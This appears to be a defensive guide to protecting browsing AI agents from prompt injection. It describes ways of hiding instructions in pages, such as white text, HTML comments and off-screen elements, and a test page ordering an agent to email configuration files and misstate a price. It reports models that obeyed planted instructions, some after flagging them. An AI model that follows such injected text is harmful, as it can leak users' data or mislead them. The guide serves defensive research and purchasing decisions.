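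OpenAI's link check compares the exact address an agent is about to open with an index of public pages. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address matches, the agent may open it automatically. If it doesn't, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The check is meant to prevent leaks through the address, and OpenAI doesn't promise that the page is accurate or free of injected instructions.

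For users who handle sensitive data, OpenAI offers a stricter, optional setting called Lockdown Mode. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits images. These restrictions are fixed software rules, so a malicious page can't get around them by persuading the model. Willison approves of the mode for this reason, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

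OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page as it stood in early December 2026, sets out several limits:

- Injected instructions in stored pages or uploaded files can still distort an answer.
- Stored pages may be out of date.
- Users can turn the mode off for a single chat.
- In workspaces that an employer manages, connected apps stay available unless an administrator restricts them.
- The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

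For connected apps, OpenAI advises against any write action whose effects an outsider might see. Codex has its own internet settings, where developers can choose which sites and types of request to allow. Allowing only requests that read pages would block ordinary uploads, but the agent could still leak data in the web addresses it requests.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI then patched the flaw. A buyer can still reasonably prefer fixed rules to a model's judgement, but fixed rules don't guarantee protection against faults in the surrounding software.

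### What user confirmation stops

Meta and Brave rely on the user to approve dangerous steps. This works when the approval request shows the user something obviously wrong. For example, most people would refuse if an agent comparing hotels asked to post a login code on Reddit. Similarly, when OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks for approval.

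Asking users to confirm actions is a much weaker safeguard when they see many requests, most of them harmless. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

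In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. One permission request in each session was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and still missed about one command in ten.

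Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers' own work was not at risk, and people may be more careful when it is. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline during sessions, and other research has found similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

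Automated review also has limits. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model and hadn't adapted them to this defence. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant questions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious package that looks like a normal part of the job. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

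Developers can make better use of people's attention by asking for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans will reflect taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read questions that matter to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings for those that can't. It also raises the question of what a refusal means if the agent can reach the same result another way. Developers should therefore make a refusal block the result as well as the particular command, so that an agent refused permission to publish a file can't publish it by other means.

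Before paying, the hotel agent could ask the user once to confirm the hotel, dates, total and cancellation terms, using details from the booking system rather than the hotel's page. The user would then have a good chance of noticing a wrong date or an extra night.

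## Preparing pages before the model reads them

Developers can make injections less likely to work by processing a page before the model reads it. The agent's software sets the form in which the model receives the page. It can also remove invisible text, mark the remaining text as untrusted, and run a detector, a separate program or model that flags text likely to contain an injected instruction. Each of these measures helps somewhat, but they can also remove information the agent needs, and they aren't reliable enough to replace limits on the agent's access.

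### Five forms of the same page

| Form | What the model receives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | The words between the page's tags | Layout, styling and any sign that text was hidden; often comments and image descriptions |
| HTML | Words, tags, scripts and comments | HTTP headers, and styling kept in separate files |
| Raw response | The HTML and the headers | Anything that scripts add after the page loads |
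| Snapshot | An outline of the loaded page, with its headings, links and buttons | Most of the markup, and some controls |
| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Comments, headers, closed menus and pop-up labels |

A snapshot usually comes from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of a snapshot. On some pages, though, the snapshot hides important controls or lists them in a confusing order.

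The form also affects whether the agent gets the right answer. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works mainly from screenshots, reports that some sites store digits as rare characters that look like numbers only in the site's own font. If a hotel did this with its prices, the extracted text would contain nonsense where a person sees €140. A screenshot would show the price, but not values that appear only when the pointer rests on a chart or map.

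More capable models can make better use of the detail in HTML. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. A developer who switches to accessibility-tree snapshots for safety may therefore lose some accuracy.

Two programs that produce the same output format can also keep different parts of a page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared three text extractors on 2,000 pages that contained only a title, metadata and links. One extractor found no main text on 1,999 of them, while the other two kept the text of the links. Developers should check what their own extractor passes to the model.

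### Six instructions on a page about bins

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test of an agent system he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants. Five were invisible to an ordinary visitor: an HTML comment, a block styled not to display, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note. Together, the instructions told the agent to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outsider, start another agent, and tell the user that a £52 subscription was free.

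Text extraction removed the comment and the alternative text because neither belongs to the page's ordinary text. The other four instructions reached the model as normal sentences. An extractor reads the HTML without applying the styling, so it treats white text like any other text.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them. With one page and three runs, the test is better evidence about extraction than about the model's resistance to injected instructions. Saxton's system doesn't rely on that resistance, because once a run has read a page, a program outside the model blocks it from writing, sending or running anything.

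### How often models obeyed in each form

Khodayari and colleagues tested the effect of the page's form on a larger scale. They drew 100 different injections from their collection, each on a page where they had found it, and gave every page in four forms to 13 models, asking for a summary each time. They read all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead.

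| Form | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Their explanation is that HTML and snapshots preserve clues that an instruction is hidden or out of place, while plain text makes the instruction look like part of the article. Models of up to 8 billion parameters obeyed 8% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the groups of larger models.

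The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading. Both forms are long, and many runs failed because the page exceeded the model's input limit. The model produced no summary in those runs, so it couldn't obey an injection. Excluding the failed runs raises the rates to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so failures don't seem to explain the whole gap. However, small models were the most sensitive to long inputs and also the most likely to obey, so this correction is probably too small.

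Snapshots allow a fairer comparison with plain text because few snapshot runs failed. But part of their advantage may come from injections that never reached the model, since browsers normally leave undisplayed elements out of the accessibility tree. A developer is protected whether the model ignores an instruction or never receives it, but only the second protection would fail if an attacker put the instruction in a visible paragraph.

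In six runs, the model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. A warning in an agent's answer therefore doesn't prove that the injection failed.

The experiment covered only one task, and the models had no tools to misuse. It also predates today's strongest models. The percentages therefore don't reliably indicate how often a current agent would obey hidden instructions, but they do support removing content that visitors can't see before converting a page to plain text.

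### Removing text that people cannot see

Software can easily delete comments, headers and metadata, but to find hidden text in the body of a page, it has to load the page in a browser and check how each element appears. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) used an automated browser this way to save the visible text separately from the full source.

A check for the standard settings that stop an element from displaying would catch only 281 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Far more had too little contrast with the background (2,397), were behind another element (1,860) or lay outside the visible window (1,802). Many combined several methods. The software can't delete everything outside the window, because that includes whatever a visitor would scroll down to read.

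Legitimate pages hide text too. *Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (2026) gives the example of a navigation menu that opens when a visitor clicks or hovers. A hotel might put its cancellation terms in a collapsed panel, and an agent that discarded the panel could book a room without knowing that the deposit was non-refundable. A safer filter would remove only text that a visitor could not reveal through ordinary actions such as clicking or scrolling.

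Hidden text is also too common to count as evidence of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 4.9 million (3.4%) contained HTML comments, which a person can't see on the site but an agent receives in the raw source. This count excludes markers that are hidden by design and don't instruct an agent.

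Removing hidden text can help even when the model is good at ignoring strange commands, because hidden text can change an agent's work without looking like an attack. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz. The printed page showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the PDF's text layer also contained a sixth problem and some odd instructions. Both assistants ignored the odd instructions but solved the sixth problem, even though they had noticed it wasn't on the printed page. Neither added a sixth problem when Howard gave them a version without the hidden text. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the test can't show how often this happens.

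### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also leave a page's words in place and show the model where they came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways of doing this at Microsoft:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between the words, so a hotel's page might read "Breakfast^is^included".
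- **Encoding** converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

The developer's standing instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

The team tested 1,000 artificial documents on OpenAI models of the time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate in one test was about 60%. A written warning barely changed the rate, but delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced these rates to 0% and 1.8% respectively, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes in its ordinary work when reading encoded text, a problem GPT-4 mostly avoided.

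These figures come from variations on one simple attack, which asked the model to reply with a particular word. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. They suggested changing the mark for every request. If the software picks five characters at random from a set of 20, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible marks, so an attacker is unlikely to guess the right one.

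Microsoft's researchers didn't know why spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later Google study, found that Google's version worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, so that the model split them into different tokens. If so, the marks disrupt familiar attack wording more than they help the model tell whose text to trust, and their effect could vary with the wording and the model.

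Researchers still compare new defences with spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026), for instance, uses the delimiting version, which Hines and colleagues recommended against. A buyer who reads that a product beats spotlighting should check which version it beat.

### What detectors catch and what they cost

A detector gives each page a score, and the software treats the page as an attack if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages.

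In November 2025, Perplexity, Comet's maker, published a detailed design in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). The design labels every tool that can return text from outsiders. When such a tool finishes, the software sends its raw output to a prompt-injection detector, because an AI-written summary might omit the attack or already be influenced by it. The detector splits a long page into pieces and checks them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. If the detector flags any piece, the software blocks the whole page and gives the agent a short notice that doesn't repeat the suspicious text. Zhang and colleagues also propose sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

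The detector was trained and tested on 14,719 artificial web pages with 11 types of attack. Some pages also contained harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. Average accuracy across the detectors in the study fell from 90.2% on pages with no such features to 81.2% on pages with three.

On the test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of attacks, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. It took less than a second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model that was less accurate overall, took 23 to 36 seconds depending on its settings. When attacks were in kinds of places that BrowseSafe hadn't seen in training, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788.

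In Perplexity's follow-up, *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a page that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose detector by F1 score, but it wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the format. A much smaller detector trained on the pairs wrongly flagged 1.35% of pages as HTML, 5.8% as snapshots and 7.4% as Markdown, a simple text format. It takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. Its published scores imply that, at a stricter threshold that flags about 1% of harmless pages, it catches about 97% of attacks in HTML but only about 84% in the other two formats.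 A buyer should therefore ask for results in the format the agent will use.

The small detector's training and test pages came from the same process, so it may do worse on pages from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors with high F1 scores could still label harmless text about security as an attack with near certainty.

An agent can't simply rely on the model doing the task to detect injections. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the classification test. They defined following broadly, to include adopting a tone that only the injection had requested. Still, it makes sense to run detection as a separate step and have ordinary software act on the result.

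### Eight true alarms and 10,000 false ones

Detector tests usually contain about as many attacked pages as harmless ones, but attacks are much rarer on the web. Khodayari and colleagues' count was about eight affected pages per million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it produces:

true alarms = 8 × 0.95 ≈ 8

false alarms = 999,992 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

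Only about one of the detector's alarms in 1,300 is correct. For an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day, the detector would raise about ten false alarms a day and fewer than three correct ones a year. For half the alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless page in 130,000.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are where the agent works:

| Affected pages | True alarms per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are correct |
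|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 per 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The same detector could therefore be quite useful on a forum full of planted comments but almost useless as an alarm for general browsing. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) likewise argues for judging detectors at a low false-alarm rate, since a deployed detector processes far more harmless text than attacks.

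Data from Perplexity's own agent suggest that false alarms are a problem in practice. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's detector had flagged, and added others that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three models vote on every page and confirmed 58,036 injections. Even if the detector had flagged every confirmed page, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct. The voting models make mistakes too, but probably not enough for most of the alarms to have been correct.

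Adding a second detector doesn't easily solve this. *WAInjectBench* (2025) combined several detectors, flagging a text if any one of them did, and found that the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts. Requiring two detectors to agree would remove many of these false alarms but would also let through attacks that only one of them detects.

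### Blocking pages or limiting actions

An agent that blocks every flagged page loses information whenever the detector flags a harmless one. If the agent needs 20 pages to compare hotels in Ghent and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them independently, the chance of losing at least one page is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The user might never learn that the best hotel was on the blocked page.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of blocking pages by putting their small detector in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On pages with the original injections, the attack success rate fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. On clean pages, the agent completed 91.2% of its tasks, down from 97.9%. If those rates held for a million single-page tasks, eight of them on pages with injections, blocking would prevent about 0.2 successful attacks and spoil about 66,000 ordinary tasks. The benchmark's clean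 pages may be harder to classify than average ones, so the real number of spoiled tasks could be much lower. It would have to be thousands of times lower for blocking to be worthwhile against minor harms. Attackers who adapt to a detector also get past it far more often.

A false alarm is much less disruptive if the agent can keep reading but temporarily loses the ability to pay, send messages or open addresses it has composed. The software can restore these abilities after the user approves a specific action, or continue the task in a new session without the flagged page. Most browsing tasks would finish without the user noticing the limits. If a single mistake would be serious, as when the agent has access to a company's payments, the software should apply these limits after the agent reads any untrusted page, as Saxton's does, because a detector will miss some attacks. Blocking whole pages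 makes more sense where attacks are common or where the agent can easily find the same information elsewhere.

Limits on actions don't protect a hotel ranking, so an agent doing that kind of task can keep the flagged page and tell the user that it contains text aimed at AI assistants. Saxton's agents did this when they reported the price of bin collections.

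## Choosing a model that resists instructions in pages

Any text that isn't removed when a page is prepared reaches the model, and models differ enormously in how often they obey instructions in it. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did what the attacker wanted in 2.4% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.5 did so in 91.4%. Few decisions about an agent change the attack success rate as much as the choice of model. Much of the gap probably comes from how developers train their models to treat untrusted text.

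### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 with a comparison to operating systems. An operating system runs its own core in kernel mode, with full control of the machine, and gives ordinary programs much less power. Language models at the time in effect ran every instruction in kernel mode.

To teach GPT-3.5 the ranking, the team trained it on artificial examples. In some, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, and the target response followed both. For example, a developer might set up a travel assistant and the user might ask for answers in French. In others, the two conflicted, and the target was the response the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If a hotel page contained a planted instruction, the target would be an ordinary comparison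 of hotels. The model improved most, by 63%, at keeping the developer's instructions secret. It also resisted some kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

In the same year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published StruQ, which borrows from the parameterised queries that protect databases. Software outside the model puts the instruction and the retrieved text in separate slots marked by special tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the retrieved text so that an attacker can't forge them. The model then trains on examples with an extra instruction in the retrieved text, each paired with an answer to the real instruction alone. After this training, handwritten attacks on two open models succeeded less than 2% of the time, but computer-optimised attacks still often worked.

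SecAlign, a later method from Berkeley and Meta, also shows the model wrong answers during training. Each example contains an input with an injection, a good response that does the user's task and a bad response that follows the injection. Training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. This reduced the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of the rate under the best earlier defence.

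StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only two levels, instruction and data, whereas a commercial agent has to rank its maker's safety rules and input from the developer, the user and various tools. As of June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published training method that handled more than three or four levels, and none that penalised a serious violation more than a trivial one. Such methods penalise a model as much for obeying a page that asks for random numbers as for obeying one that asks for passwords.

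### Rewarding the model for resisting attacks

Since late 2025, AI labs have described training models by attacking them while they work as agents and rewarding them for resisting. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5, describes reinforcement learning on simulated web content that contains injections. The model earns a reward when it identifies a malicious instruction and refuses to follow it, even if the instruction sounds official or urgent. Anthropic also has human researchers attack its browser agent because they consistently find more inventive attacks than automated systems do.

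OpenAI trains the models it sells on attacks found by a second model, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and rewarded it for finding attacks. Google's 2025 study of Gemini's defences describes a related method, in which automated attackers wrote injections and Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to carry on with the user's request.

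OpenAI's own tests suggest a large improvement from one generation to the next. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 0.21% for its successor, about 18 times lower. (A system card is the safety report a laboratory publishes with a new model.) But the attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, which was also used in training. On attacks written by outsiders, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. The outsiders' test deserves more weight from a buyer, because real attackers take no part in OpenAI's training.

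Another of OpenAI's tests gave the agent a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the messages in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the messages.

This kind of training needs an automatic way to tell whether an attack worked. Software can easily check whether the agent sent an email or made a payment, but it would be much harder to determine whether the agent ranked a hotel first on its merits or because of a sentence on the hotel's page. Training may therefore protect users better against unwanted payments than against slanted recommendations.

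### Figures from the system cards

The most detailed recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, two months before Fable 5.2. Several of its tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's "probes" are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a check on the agent's actions.

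| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | On | About 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Off | 2.64% |
| Same | Same | Same | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, clicking and typing in other programs | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Off | 0.07% |
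| Same | Same | Same | Probes | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Newer, stronger Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Off | 56.87% |
| Same | Same | Same | Probes | 12.80% |
| GPT-6 Astra, agent tasks | GPT-Red | Average over single attacks | Not specified | 0.21% |

The smallest number in the last column does not necessarily belong to the most resistant model, because the rows differ in the attacker, the task and the number of tries. A change in any of these can matter more than the model. In the same 40 coding scenarios, Fable 5.1's rate was 9.26% with an earlier version of Shade and 56.87% with the newer one. Anthropic regards the newer version as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target so well.

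The share of attempts that succeed also doesn't show how the successes are spread across scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 browser attacks on Fable 5.1 worked, and these occurred in 10 of the 110 scenarios. An attacker who could try ten times in each scenario would therefore have succeeded in 9% of them.

None of these rows describes an assistant that only searches and answers. OpenAI used to report a separate injection test for search and function calls, but retired it because recent models had reached the top of the scale. The remaining tests mostly concern harmful actions, so a company whose agent compares hotels or suppliers can't learn from them how often a page can change the agent's ranking.

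### When a different model reads the page

An older model answers some of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, both in tests and for customers. This happens when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as potentially dangerous hacking or biology, and coding tasks often trigger the hacking classifier. In the test with the newer Shade attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

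The browser test showed a similar pattern. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts (about 121), and 20 of those attacks worked, a rate of about 17%. When Fable 5.1 handled the whole session, the rate was below 1%. So a safeguard against a different danger made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

This doesn't make Fable 5.1 immune. Gray Swan trained the first Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new one, and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 is a close relative of Opus 4.8, so attacks developed on it would likely work best on Opus 4.8. An attacker who had practised on Fable 5.1 would probably do better against it than these zeros suggest.

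A buyer should ask the supplier which model answers when a filter is triggered, and how that model performs under attack. The same questions apply to any service that passes some requests to a cheaper model.

### Comparing one supplier with another

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is the closest thing to a common standard. It replays attacks from public competitions, and Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer, and they are designed to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make unwanted payments. The score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

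Anthropic and OpenAI published results from nearly identical versions of the same test within two days of each other. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. The number of attempts matters a lot, since a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

Even these figures aren't exactly comparable. Anthropic's version of the benchmark had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled. It tested the Claude models with the classifiers that hand requests to older models, but without their injection probes. The difference in safeguards should have favoured GPT-6 Astra, so Claude's lead on this benchmark is probably real.

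It doesn't carry over to FrontierBreach, where the attacks and tasks are different:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |

PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. The margins imply about 200 runs per model, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about five runs and could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far too large to be chance. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises their high success rates in its benchmark, but that gives it little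 reason to favour one laboratory over another.

A model's results also change when the benchmark changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the newer browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards, and in none with auto mode. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after the company added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Scores from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared, and a score of zero may not hold once someone writes better attacks.

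These results can rule out the models that do badly everywhere, but they can't rank the leading few. A developer who downloads an open-weight model has another reason for caution, because the supplier's probes and action checks don't come with the weights. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise lists training separately from the safeguards that operate while the model is running.

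### The public competitions

Gray Swan's benchmark draws on contests in which anyone can try to make an agent misbehave. The first large one took place in spring 2025, and its backers included the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and got agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. That is about 3% of attempts, but most agents broke a rule within 10 to 100 tries. The contest included direct attacks by users as well as indirect ones.

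*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that concentrated on indirect injection. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful while its reply gave the user no sign of it, which is closer to what a real thief would want. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was fooled at least sometimes, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both were among the strongest models of their time.

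People competing for prizes choose which models to attack, so these rates partly reflect which models looked easy to break. Competitors also learn from each other and reuse attacks that work. Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on the benchmark built from it, because participants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports benchmark results only for models that weren't targets. This makes comparisons fairer, but the published scores then only measure how models handle attacks written for other models.

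### Capable models are not always harder to fool

In both contests, a model's capability was at most weakly linked to how well it resisted attacks. The 2026 results are mixed on whether newer models resist better. On FrontierBreach, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell for the smallest share of attacks, and Grok 4.7 (33.3%) did far better than Grok 4.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro fell for 50.0% of attacks, compared with 31.4% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

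The most capable model in a supplier's range may not be the safest choice. Without safeguards, 0.28% of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, about a ninth of the rate for Fable 5.1. But in the test of clicking and typing in other programs, Sonnet 5 had the higher rate, at 2.25% compared with 0.07% for Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's indirect tests in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly lower rate (2.94%) than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%), although Sol was stronger on OpenAI's test of professional medical tasks.

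A model's resistance also depends on its settings. Letting Sonnet 5 reason before acting cut the success rate of the stronger Shade attacker from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the same setting slightly raised the rate for Opus 5. An upgrade can also bring a new weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

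A model's resistance to instructions in pages probably depends mostly on how much its lab trained it to resist them, and on which attacks the training covered. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that a request makes no sense for the task, but it is also better at carrying out any instructions it follows, including injected ones.

### When the user wants the page obeyed

A model could score perfectly on all these tests by ignoring every instruction in every page, but it would then be useless for many ordinary tasks. Recipes and repair manuals consist mostly of instructions, and a user who asks an agent to install a program "as the documentation says" wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger.

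In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained a model to ignore every instruction that arrived through browsing or tools. The model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. OpenAI now says that its training with GPT-Red aims to strengthen resistance while preserving legitimate work. An attack success rate measures only resistance, so a buyer also needs to know the share of tasks the agent completes when the user has asked it to follow a page's instructions.

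A page should have only as much authority as the user gives it. If the user asks for a summary of a recipe, the agent should report the instruction to "soak the beans overnight." If the user asks a kitchen robot to make the dish, the robot should soak the beans, but it should still treat the recipe's advice to buy a particular brand of pan as the author's opinion.

The rule is harder to apply when the attacker's request resembles a normal part of the task. Zscaler's report describes fake Python documentation that included paying for a licence, a believable step in installing software. Legitimate installation steps are also commands, so a model can't identify the malicious step just by recognising commands. It has to judge whether the user would have agreed to that step.

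Suppose the traveller to Ghent will arrive after midnight and asks the agent to follow the hotel's instructions for late check-in. If the page asks guests to email their arrival time, the agent should do so. If it also asks for a photograph of the guest's passport, even a careful person might be unsure whether to send it, since some hotels do ask for one. The developer can remove part of that decision from the model by letting the agent send only one email for this task, to the address in the booking record and without attachments.

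## Separating planning from reading

A developer can decide what an agent may do before it reads the hotel's page, for example by letting it send only one late check-in email, to the address in the booking record. Several designs extend this idea to whole tasks. They assume that a page will sometimes fool the model that reads it, so they give that model no tools. A second model, which never sees the page, chooses the actions.

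### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

Suppose a user gives the agent the web address of a bicycle shop in Ghent and asks it to email Saturday's opening hours to a colleague, Marie:

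1. The privileged model asks for the page. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name PAGE.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find Saturday's hours in PAGE. The controller supplies the text and stores the answer under the name HOURS.
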